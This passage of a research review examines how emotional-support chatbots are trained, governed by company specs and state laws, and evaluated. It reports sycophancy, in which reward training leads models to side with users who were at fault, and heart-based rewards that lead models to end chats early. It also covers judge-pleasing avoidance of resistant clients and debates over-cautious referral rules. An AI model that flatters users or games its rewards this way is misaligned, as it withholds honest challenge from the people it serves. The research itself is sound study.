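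A reply counted as endorsement if it said the poster wasn't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled the replies. Two people also labelled 150 of them, and where those two agreed, each model matched them at least 96% of the time. The models seldom labelled a reply as endorsement if it was warm but named a fault (7 of 52 cases), so they weren't just measuring warmth.

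As judged by Qwen3.6, the model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters before training. After training with no validation-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Endorsement rose by 3.1 points with Qwen3.6 as judge, and 4.4 with Gemma-4, for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the mix. With a more lenient third judge, the rise was only 1.1 points among posters who asked for honesty, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Individual runs also varied, and one with 24.6% validation-seekers shifted more than one of the runs with 50%.

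The researchers also added a request to each post, such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", but it hardly helped. Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with the request and 12.7 points without it. Such requests had little effect even on the untrained model, lowering its endorsement rate by less than four points.

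### Still telling the cases apart

If a model endorses more people who were at fault, it may have become worse at recognising fault, or it may recognise fault as well as before but side with the poster on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can distinguish these two explanations.

We can picture the model as scoring each post on how blameless the poster seems and endorsing any poster whose score passes a threshold. The scores of the two groups form overlapping bell curves. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centres. The model is somewhat reluctant to endorse when c is positive and endorses readily when c is negative.

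Both come from the two endorsement rates, through a function z that converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. The untrained model endorsed 61% of the posters who weren't at fault and 34% of those who were:

z(0.61) = 0.28 and z(0.34) = −0.41

d′ = 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69

c = −(0.28 − 0.41) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.07

The threshold was almost exactly halfway between the curves, but the curves overlapped heavily, so the model wasn't good at judging fault to begin with.

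By Qwen3.6's labels, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. The second row below applies those changes to the untrained model and converts the result to percentages. The third row shows a hypothetical model that keeps its original threshold but can no longer tell the groups apart.

| Model | Endorses posters not at fault | Endorses posters at fault | d′ | c |
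|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| With 50% validation-seekers | 79% | 49% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Imaginary model that can't tell them apart | 47% | 47% | 0 | 0.07 |

The trained model endorses both groups more often, and the gap between them stays about as wide as before. If the model had lost its ability to tell the groups apart, it would have endorsed fewer of the people who deserved endorsement. Gemma-4's labels show the same pattern, with a larger drop in c (0.69) and no clear change in d′. However, the bell curves only summarise replies, and nobody has found such a threshold inside the model.

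Training hardly changes the total number of mistakes. Of the 1,000 posts, the untrained model failed to endorse 195 people who weren't at fault and endorsed 170 who were, a total of 365 errors. The rates in the second row give about 105 and 247 for the trained model, or roughly 350. But the trained model endorses people who behaved badly about half the time, up from a third, and those are the people for whom a challenge would be most useful. Accuracy alone doesn't show this change, and by that measure the training looks harmless or slightly helpful.

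### Why the users matter more than the reward

Training with more validation-seekers also moved the model further from its original behaviour, and any large change might make a model more agreeable. To check this, the researchers compared models that had moved the same distance, measured by how much the probabilities of their replies had shifted. Those trained with more validation-seekers still endorsed more. In models trained with none, endorsement stayed within three points of the original model's, however far they had moved.

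They also replaced the emotion score with a general rating of the whole conversation. Qwen3.6 produced this rating without access to the user's hidden goal or the emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none was still 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion reward. The rating wasn't independent of the user's mood, since the conversation included the user's pleased or annoyed replies. Still, the result suggests that removing the emotion score won't necessarily solve the problem.

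When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model learned the selective strategy that Williams and colleagues had described. It endorsed at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed others less often than the untrained model did. This supports the idea that the general shift happens because users' goals are hidden, but stating the goals would be a poor remedy, because the model then based its verdict on what people had asked to hear.

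The model probably learned to endorse users because doing so raised its average reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that endorsement adds 20 points to the final mood of users who want validation and makes no difference to anyone else. If a model can't tell users apart, endorsing them all gains it nothing on average when no one wants validation, about 5 points with RLVER's mix of users, and 10 points when half of them want validation. In the actual training, opening messages revealed little about a user's goal, and the model rarely tried a challenge that could have earned a better score. Its endorsement rate for users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

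Adding users who wanted endorsement made the Qwen model endorse more, even under a different reward. An emotional reward didn't do this by itself. Wang and colleagues' default list of users' goals was enough to cause the shift, so developers who train this way should treat that list as part of the reward.

### Results on released models

The same test gave mixed results on empathy-trained models released by other groups. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their original models did, according to both judges. Kardia-R1 showed the largest change, from 30% to 64%. Before testing, the researchers had predicted a rise in an RLVER model and in MINT-4B, whose reward came from an outside rating of empathy. The RLVER model's rate rose, but MINT-4B's didn't according to Qwen3.6 and barely did according to Gemma-4. The empathy-trained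 models differ from their originals in data, reward and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER models against simulated users who manipulated them or pressed for unconditional validation. The best model scored 0.963, against 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size, but it tracked users' emotions no better by the study's measure. The study didn't measure how often the model endorsed people who were at fault, so the higher score could reflect skill under pressure or a greater willingness to give in.

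The controlled experiment was also limited to small models, mainly one with about 7 billion parameters, and one family of simulated users. A Llama model trained with 50% validation-seekers also endorsed users more often, but so did one of the Llama models trained with none, by 6 points. The mix of users may therefore not fully explain the Llama results. The tests covered only single replies about who was to blame, and nobody has shown that real users would cause the same shift.

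### From endorsement to comfort

These results only partly support the training explanation for the 2025 finding, because they concern endorsement, not reassurance. In the 2026 experiment, endorsement rose while a standard measure of emotional validation stayed about level or fell. The researchers didn't measure whether the model reframed less. It also isn't known whether the developers of the seven models in Feng and colleagues' experiment used rewards like these.

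Comfort and endorsement can still be hard to tell apart in conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe reports of a chatbot repeatedly affirming users' interpretations of what they were experiencing when the users themselves were frightened or unsure. Relatives who read the exchanges thought the users had taken ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the chatbot agreed with them.

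A study at Meta offers more direct evidence about comfort. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained versions of Llama 3 using this reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight on the heart reward, and tested each version on at least a million live user prompts.

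The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, with some of the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply ends by asking what's on their mind. The reply that the reward model scored higher leaves out the question, says that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources.

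That is a shift from exploration towards reassurance, though the missing questions also included routine ones such as "How can I help you further?" The models trained on hearts also said "bye" more often, sometimes before the user had finished. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the models had learned to end chats sooner. RLVER also ends a conversation when the user is happiest.

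A different reward can encourage a model to move beyond reassurance. Huang and colleagues replaced RLVER's emotion score with criteria that a separate model writes for each turn. That model was trained on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. Its criteria cover understanding and reframing the problem, validating feelings, and strengthening the person's ability to act. It gave the most weight to validation early in a conversation, and to understanding and reframing after about the eighth turn.

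The resulting chatbot paraphrased less, advised less and reframed more than RLVER. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology chose its reply 51.5% of the time, against 24.6% for RLVER and 23.9% for a third system. The training conversations lasted only eight turns, so the later change in weights can't explain much of these results. The criteria themselves probably explain more, since they could reward a good reframing directly, before it affected the user's mood.

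## Rules that limit how far general-purpose models act as therapists

A model might also offer only comfort because its developer or lawmakers want it to. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave, including when a user is in distress, and several American states have passed laws on AI therapy. If such rules limit what models attempt, low scores for re-authoring may partly reflect a deliberate choice.

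### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under the mental health section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the model should begin by acknowledging the user's feelings. It should avoid "unrealistic reassurances", diagnoses and recommendations of specific treatments. It should help the person feel heard, explore what they are going through and point them towards further help, rather than "fixing" the problem.

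OpenAI's examples go beyond the trust building followed by referral that this guidance seems to describe. In one, a user is thinking of cutting off all their friends because "they never understand me anyway". In the approved reply, the assistant sympathises, suggests that friends who don't get it right away may still care, and asks whether the user has shared their feelings with them. This is reframing, which would suit Ruth's message about her sister quite well.

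In another example, a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems calm, OpenAI approves of asking about times when the newscasters said nothing related to those thoughts. If the user is stressed, OpenAI marks the same reply as flawed because it ignores the distress, and prefers one that offers sympathy and suggests talking to a clinician. At least for beliefs like this one, the model should question less when the user is more upset.

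OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can override them. The mental health section is a user-level default, so a company building a service on the same model could instruct it to lead a re-authoring conversation. "Respect real-world ties" is a root-level rule, which neither developers nor users can override. It bars the model from any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".

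OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current edition, dated 29 October 2026, as organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that lets the model raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but not treat its prediction of what they will decide "as a decision the user has already made". He found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, which gives a model little guidance on hard cases. Deciding whether to question an upset person's account of a family quarrel is surely a hard case.

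Anthropic's position has shifted. In June 2025, it wrote that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection". By January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) accepted that some people would rely on Claude for emotional support. The document says Claude should give that support while making clear that it hopes the person has good help elsewhere. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should also care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest, which rules out soothing Ruth with something false.

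Askell and colleagues explicitly reject a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when emotions come up, which would cut many conversations short. They argue that if Anthropic trained Claude to follow this rule, Claude might learn that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. They also consider excessive caution a real drawback. However, they let companies that build on Claude restrict it, and they would have Claude simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics.

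### OpenAI's training for sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, about five months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 trained to handle distress better. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the model should recognise distress, de-escalate the conversation and guide people towards professional care when appropriate. If a conversation suggests emotional reliance, the model should also encourage contact with other people.

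The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used to train the model and track its performance. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the models' replies, or advising on the approach. The table gives the results. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. The other two comparisons are with the August version of GPT-5.

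| Area | Fall in unwanted replies, live traffic (estimate) | Fall in unwanted replies, rated by clinicians | Replies that met the target in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians' figures are the most persuasive because they come from people judging more than 1,800 replies, but they also show the smallest improvement. In the first row, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while clinicians found 39% fewer unwanted replies. The different starting models may explain some of this gap, but a model also tends to do well on a test that follows the same guides as its training. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, so even experts often differed over what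 counted as a good one.

None of these figures measures therapeutic change. A reply could meet all of OpenAI's aims without helping the user see their life differently. But the training does seem to teach more than comfort. One of OpenAI's sample replies is to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It includes a plain statement that this isn't happening, a grounding exercise (naming five things the user can see, then four they can touch) and a closing question about what feels most frightening. By contrast, Baldo and colleagues found that models leading a session almost never started an exercise.

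Outside testing has also focused on emergencies. In August 2026, the research group Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. The following month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most tests had focused on emergencies, so less was known about other mental health conversations, such as Ruth's.

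### What the law restricts

Developers can revise their own rules, but they have to obey the law wherever they offer a product. The best-known legal restriction is Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

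The Illinois Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes emotional support, reassurance and empathy offered to someone in distress. A clinic that let a chatbot comfort its clients would therefore have much the same legal problem as one that let it do deeper therapeutic work, such as interpreting their childhood experiences.

Other states have set different limits. Two California laws, for example, took effect on 1 January 2026. State law on chatbots is changing too quickly for any short list to stay complete.

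| Law | Main requirement | Does it reach a general-purpose assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | Probably not, if the company doesn't offer it as therapy, though the definition of therapy is broad |
| Nevada AB 406, July 2025 | Companies may not claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or supply one specifically programmed to do so | The ban on claims does; the ban on supply targets specialised systems |
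| Utah HB 452, May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and follow limits on advertising and the sale of users' data | Only if the company presents it as therapy or a reasonable person would take it for that |
| California AB 489, January 2026 | AI systems may not imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice | Yes |
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for suicidal users and, where someone could mistake them for a person, a notice that they are AI | Possibly, since the definition turns on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs |

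The strictest of these rules depend on what a company says it is selling. Someone in Chicago can ask an ordinary assistant what spending six hours at a colleague's bedside shows about her, and the assistant can answer. A company that offered the public the same conversation as narrative therapy, without a licensed therapist conducting it, would break the Illinois law. Feng and colleagues' system, INT, would therefore be hard to sell there as therapy, although its users gave it the best ratings for the later stages. These laws may slow specialised systems more than they change what general-purpose models do.

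### The four stages under these rules

Both companies encourage trust building. OpenAI tells its models to acknowledge feelings and avoid judgment, which is much of what a narrative therapist does in the first few minutes. The main limit is on false comfort. A model can tell Ruth that the silence must have hurt, but it shouldn't promise that her sister will call.

Neither company's rules prevent most externalizing. The ban on diagnosis even suits it, since a name like "The Tally" is not a diagnosis, and Carey and Russell prefer a client's own name for a problem to a clinical label. The exception is a user who already believes that an outside force controls their thoughts. Talking about a problem as a character with its own intentions could reinforce that belief, and OpenAI tells its models not to affirm such beliefs.

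The rules are less clear about re-authoring. Asking Ruth what made her stay at the hospital fits OpenAI's instruction to explore what people are experiencing, and the 2026 passage on helping users reflect supports it more directly. A planned course of narrative therapy comes closer to treatment, which the 2025 edition tells the model not to recommend. That edition also warns against pretending to know what a user is going through. This should discourage ready-made interpretations more than questions that let Ruth find her own meaning, although Notsu and colleagues found that models tended to supply the meaning themselves.

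The companies encourage contact with other people, which is easy to confuse with the last stage, "reconnecting". In its sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI, OpenAI has the model explain that it is there to add to what people give the user, "not replace them". But advice to ring a friend or see a counsellor is different from re-membering, in which Ruth could draw on Mrs Hale, whom she can no longer ring. The published rules permit re-membering questions without encouraging them, and a model could send every user to a friend or a professional without asking any.

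### Whether restraint is right

A good argument for restraint is that a chatbot usually can't assess the person it is talking to. It has one side of the story, in text, and can't check whether Ruth has slept or is safe at home. It also can't follow up, so it may never learn that an interpretation went badly. When White's questions led Liam to contact a lost friend, White was there to hear how it went and could have helped if the friend had turned Liam away.

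A question that helps most users rethink a belief could harm some who are psychotic, manic or suicidal, and the number of users makes this risk more serious. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If those shares held for the billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, that would be about 700,000 and 1.5 million people a week.

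However, most people who bring their troubles to a chatbot are not in an emergency, and rules written for emergencies can leave them with only sympathy and a referral. A referral does little for someone who can't afford a therapist or has to wait months for one. If a chatbot tells Ruth every week that her feelings make sense and that she could talk to a professional, she may feel better each time but keep missing her niece's concerts.

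There are strong reasons for restraint with diagnosis, treatment plans and users who may be losing touch with reality. The reasons are much weaker for a question like "what made you stay?", because a model can ask it without claiming clinical authority and Ruth can decline to answer. Developers could keep the limits in the first three cases and still encourage more of these questions, but a model would have to judge from text alone which users may be losing touch with reality.

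### An untested explanation

No study has linked any of these rules to the gap that Feng and colleagues measured, so this explanation is untested. The timing also weakens it, because OpenAI's October 2025 training changed GPT-5, while the experiment used GPT-4o, and Anthropic published its constitution well after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier rules could still have had an effect, since OpenAI said that the 2025 changes to its Spec made "longstanding goals" more explicit.

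OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules also can't explain the gap in the other five models, which came from different companies, including Gemini, which had the widest. Those companies may have had similar policies, but a more direct possible cause is the experiment's own prompt, which instructed all seven models to offer simple comfort to users who felt low.

Newer models don't seem tightly limited to comfort either. Notsu and colleagues tested three models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and few replies offered only comfort. The messages the models were answering described everyday troubles, which may not trigger the mental health rules, but participants in the 2025 experiment also talked about ordinary personal difficulties.

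OpenAI could test the idea because it has versions of GPT-5 from before and after the October 2025 training. It could have people talk to each version, without a therapist prompt, and fill in Feng and colleagues' questionnaire. If the later version scored higher on reassurance and lower on the transformative dimension, the training would be a likely cause. Outside researchers could run a cheaper test by adding OpenAI's mental health guidance to an open model's system prompt and counting how often its replies still included questions about what people's own stories meant to them.

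## What user ratings and automated judges miss

The quality of a questionnaire or a count of questions depends on who does the scoring. Users, clinicians and language models can all score a chatbot's replies, but they notice different things. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had all three score replies from the same set. Ordinary readers missed 40% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both marked, and they found the more endorsing replies about as helpful as the rest.

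### Friends endorse, therapists reframe

Chi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts, half from venting forums and half from advice forums. The model answered each post once with no system prompt, once with a short prompt casting it as the writer's close friend, and once with a short prompt casting it as their licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the replies for nine behaviours, which fell statistically into three groups.

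| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies containing each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings, calming the person, affirming their worth | 80–93% |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology, disputing a judgement about blame | 68–85% |
| Endorse | Agreeing about causes and motives, agreeing about blame, raising the emotional intensity | 19–40% |

GPT-5.6 rarely offered only comfort, which fits what Notsu and colleagues found. But "You're not selfish for wanting a night off" counts as a reframe because it contradicts the writer's self-blame, though most people would call it reassurance. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often the model helped anyone see events differently.

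Replies that soothed more also tended to reframe more (a correlation of 0.31), so comfort wasn't replacing reframing. Soothing was almost unrelated to endorsing (0.04), so a reply's warmth barely predicts whether the model has taken the writer's side.

The personas changed the mix. The table shows the shift from the replies without a persona, in standard deviations.

| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
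|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The effects are modest. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves a typical reply from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The friend persona stated a guess about motives or outcomes as fact in 13 percentage points more replies than the therapist persona did, and agreed about blame in 7 points more. Neither persona was more likely to raise the emotional intensity. The friend might tell Ruth that her sister clearly doesn't respect her as calmly as another reply would say that the silence must have hurt.

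The gap between the personas was larger for people who were venting. Length explains part of the difference in reframing. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, that difference shrank from 0.30 to 0.17 standard deviations, while the difference in endorsing grew from 0.31 to 0.43.

The prompt in Feng and colleagues' 2025 experiment mixed the two roles by describing a narrative therapy counselor who should talk "like a close friend". The friend instruction may have slightly reduced reframing, but a drop of 0.08 is far too small to explain the gap. The therapist result is more useful to a developer because a two-sentence prompt made the model both warmer and more willing to question the writer's account.

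### What ordinary readers notice

Chi and colleagues then recruited 94 American adults online. Each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that a model had written them, and filled in a simplified version of the scoring sheet. About three people rated each reply. The researchers compared the majority's verdict with that of the two clinically trained raters, using only the cases on which those two agreed.

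| Behaviour | Present, and the majority saw it | Absent, and the majority saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

The 60% comes from 18 of 30 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, and it may be no worse than the figure for reframing. The direction of the readers' mistakes is a more reliable pattern. They saw comfort in 41% of cases where both experts saw none, and missed much of the endorsement that both experts saw.

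Experts also find endorsement hard to identify. The trained raters' agreement score was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing, and the 30 cases leave out everything they disputed. The difference between "that was a hurtful thing to do" and "she wanted to hurt you" is clear in isolation but harder to notice in the middle of a kind paragraph.

Errors like these hide differences between systems. If readers make mistakes at the same rate whichever prompt produced the reply, then:

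difference they report = true difference × (share of present cases seen + share of absent cases seen as absent − 1)

For endorsing, the bracketed term is 0.60 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.46. The 13-point difference between friend and therapist would therefore appear as about 6 points in lay ratings, which a small study could easily miss. The term is almost the same for soothing (0.45) and reframing (0.47), so lay ratings would also shrink a real improvement in reframing by about half.

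Readers' overall ratings showed the difference even less clearly. On a scale from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, they gave replies written without a persona 2.73, the friend's replies 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. They correctly guessed which persona had written a reply 48% of the time, against 33% by chance, so they could tell that the replies differed, but they found them about equally helpful. All of them were reading about a stranger's trouble, though, and Ruth might rate a reply that sided with her against her sister quite differently.

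### From ratings to training data

If a company chose a persona by asking users which was more helpful, its choice between a model that endorses more and one that reframes more would be more or less random. Both would score well, so the company would have no reason to suspect a problem.

If raters are indifferent to endorsement, replies with and without it earn equal scores, and preference training leaves the mix unchanged. Chi and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that raters would fail to correct endorsement, but not that they would encourage it. Raters would encourage it only if they preferred it, as Chatbot Arena voters did when they favored answers that went along with their invalid moral claims.

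Suppose a developer tried to fix this by telling raters to mark down endorsement, and 300 of 1,000 replies endorsed something they shouldn't. With the error rates above, a majority of readers would flag 180 of those replies and 98 harmless ones. The total of 278 is close to 300, so an evaluation that reported only the overall rate would seem accurate. But the labels would make poor training data, because 120 endorsing replies would go unpenalized and more than a third of the penalties would fall on harmless replies. A single rater would probably do worse than a majority, since individual readers' scores for endorsement barely agreed with one another (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

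Models with the full scoring sheet did better than the readers. On endorsing, Qwen and Claude each agreed with the average of the two experts at about 0.64, compared with 0.41 for the readers' average. A language model with precise instructions is therefore a reasonable tool for this job, though the comparison used only two experts and 60 replies. The instructions matter a great deal, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that criteria for "supportiveness" could penalise a challenge.

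Chi and colleagues scored only the first reply to each post, so even a perfect judge of these replies would learn nothing about the later stages of therapy. A model's first answer doesn't show whether it would later have responded to Ruth's passing mention of the hospital.

### Clients who agree too easily

Researchers usually test long conversations with a simulated client, but a language model playing a client tends to cooperate. *When Clients Stop Following* describes simulated clients who start out resistant and stop resisting within a few turns, whatever the counsellor does. Such a client might say "I suppose I never thought of it that way" after the first reframing question. A judge reading the transcript sees an insight follow the question and credits the counsellor with progress, even though a clumsier question would have produced the same reply.

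Feng and colleagues suspected the same of their own simulated clients, and *CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence. Two psychology professionals talked to its simulated clients and rated them out of 7. The clients scored 6.31 for staying in role but only 3.83 for challenging the counsellor, the lowest of six scores. Psychologists had also written rules for each client, such as stubbornly refusing suggestions at first, but these raised the score for challenge by only 0.25.

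In the resistant-client study, each simulated client's resistance comes from a written set of beliefs. Ruth's might include "If I tell people I'm upset, they lose interest." Before each reply, the simulator checks whether the counsellor has touched on one of these beliefs and whether the counsellor's behaviour seems to confirm it. If the counsellor hurries on to a homework task, Ruth takes this as confirmation and withdraws. If the counsellor does something that contradicts the belief, she may open up a little. Cognitive therapy experts found the resistance fairly plausible, with average scores mostly between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5.

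The researchers tested 19 counsellor models with 30 of these clients and with cooperative ones. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-v3.2, Gemini 3.1 and MiniMax-M2.5), and the rest were specialised for counselling, including four versions of the researchers' own system, STREAMS. DeepSeek-v3.2 simulated all the clients and judged the transcripts.

The general-purpose models scored highest on most measures. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored 9.33 for cognitive-therapy skill, while SoulChat2, a model trained for counselling, scored 5.39. Surprisingly, all four general-purpose models scored higher on this measure with resistant clients than with cooperative ones. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 8.52 with cooperative clients. By contrast, SoulChat2 scored 1.67 points lower with resistant clients than with cooperative ones.

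The researchers' explanation is that the general-purpose models avoided clients' resistance. When a client was reluctant, these models explained psychology and clarified more, but seldom engaged with the reluctance itself. Reassurance was more typical when clients cooperated. Their clients stayed cooperative in more than 70% of turns. On this reading, the judge's scores reflected how smooth the conversation was rather than how skilful.

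This is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the researchers suggest. A good therapist also provokes less resistance, and a count of resistant turns doesn't show whether the chatbot soothed a client's suspicion or changed the subject. The researchers treat explicit resistance in 26% of client turns with GPT-5.4 as a sign of avoidance, yet they describe a version of STREAMS with a rate of 23% as engaging with resistance. With MiniMax the rate was 52%, which is hard to reconcile with clients cooperating more than 70% of the time.

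Human experts rated only two specialised models and the four versions of STREAMS, so their ratings can't show whether the automated judge overrated the general-purpose models. Of the six systems they rated, the experts preferred the one the judge scored highest for cognitive-therapy skill. In that system, GPT-5.4 wrote the replies and a separate small model chose the strategy.

The study's most useful idea may be its measure of responsiveness, which gives more weight to the moments when a client does something unexpected:

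weight of a client's turn = −log₂(probability of that turn)

The measure scores how closely the counsellor's reply depends on what the client has just said, giving more weight to client turns that are harder to predict. A turn with a one-in-two chance has a weight of 1, while a turn with a one-in-sixteen chance has a weight of 4. A client who always agrees supplies almost no surprising turns, so a conversation with one reveals little about whether the counsellor can adapt. By this measure, GPT-5.4 was the most responsive of all 19 models with resistant clients (1.15, against 0.79 for the best STREAMS version). The researchers discount that result because they think GPT-5.4 used its responsiveness to defuse resistance. They may be right, but their measure doesn't show this.

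### High marks for single replies

Counselling benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, differ mainly in how much of a conversation they cover, and the shortest produce the best scores. In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write replies to conversations from Liu and colleagues' emotional support dataset. GPT-4.1 scored the replies out of 5 for fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.59, with 4.9 for empathy.

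A score of 4.9 leaves hardly any room for a better model to score higher. None of the four criteria covers whether the person came away with a different view of the problem. Models did much worse on the benchmark's separate tests of sycophancy, which a developer who looked only at the emotional support scores would have missed. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rejected only 36% of statements in which users proposed something harmful or irresponsible.

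Experts also give single replies high marks. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) had two evaluators with psychiatric training rate 4,500 replies from nine models, most of them released in 2024. The replies averaged 4.29 out of 5. They scored higher for interpretation (4.85) than for empathy (4.03), the reverse of the usual pattern. But the researchers had prompted the models to answer as psychiatrists offering "clear guidance", and their "interpretation" seems to mean understanding what the user meant and conveying it clearly, which is easier than finding a pattern the user hasn't seen. With a different prompt or definition, the same models could score higher for empathy than for interpretation.

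### What longer tests can detect

Models tend to score lower when they are tested on a whole conversation. In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) worked with clinical psychologists to design realistic multi-turn therapy conversations and tested 12 leading models on them. All 12 averaged below 4 out of 6, and they scored lowest on AI-specific communication habits. These results are a useful check on the score of 4.9 out of 5, but an average over a whole conversation doesn't show where it went wrong.

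CARE-Bench comes closer to measuring deeper change because it scores facilitating change separately from creating a therapeutic environment. Its 500 simulated clients come from published Chinese counselling cases. Across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, facilitating change got the lowest average score of the four counselling skills. Wang and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of confrontation, as most models didn't challenge clients who contradicted themselves or avoided a subject.

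| Who scored the sessions | Therapeutic environment | Facilitating change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.15 | 3.43 | 0.72 |
| Two psychologists, on a sample of 100 | 4.09 | 3.60 | 0.49 |

This is some of the best independent support for the 2025 finding, because the gap appeared in the psychologists' ratings as well as the model's. However, there was no human counsellor for comparison. The psychologists' difference of 0.49 is within the range that clients of human therapists reported between connection and insight on the Session Impacts Scale. The questionnaires have little in common, so the match may be a coincidence, but an average human counsellor may not have scored evenly either.

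Simulated clients can also follow a script. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) steer them through five phases in 40 to 50 turns, from building an alliance to trying out new behaviour and ending the session. At set points, the client says something that invites a particular technique. For instance, one client says he wishes he could talk to his dead father face to face, which tests whether the model suggests the empty-chair technique, in which a client speaks to an absent person as though they were sitting opposite. A judge then compares two models' sessions on 12 skills, and the wins and losses determine each model's rating, as in chess.

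| Model | Empathy | Reframing | Moving the session forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 131 | 150 | 191 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 163 | 163 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 144 | 141 | 165 |
| PsyLLM (trained for counselling) | 139 | 104 | 73 |

PsyLLM resembles the stereotype of a comforting chatbot. It scored higher than GPT-5.2 on empathy but far lower on moving the session forward, which a test of empathy alone would not show. The three leading general-purpose models don't fit the stereotype at all.

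But these ratings are relative. If every model were poor at reframing, the best of them would still win its matches and earn a high rating, so the tournament can't show a weakness that all the models share. The scripted client also raises each subject at the right moment, which is much of a therapist's work. Baldo and colleagues found that models could carry on an exercise but rarely began one, and a client who raises the subjects would tend to hide that failure. Chen and colleagues left a few unprompted turns after each phase to see whether the model moved on by itself, which is probably the fairest test of initiative in these benchmarks.

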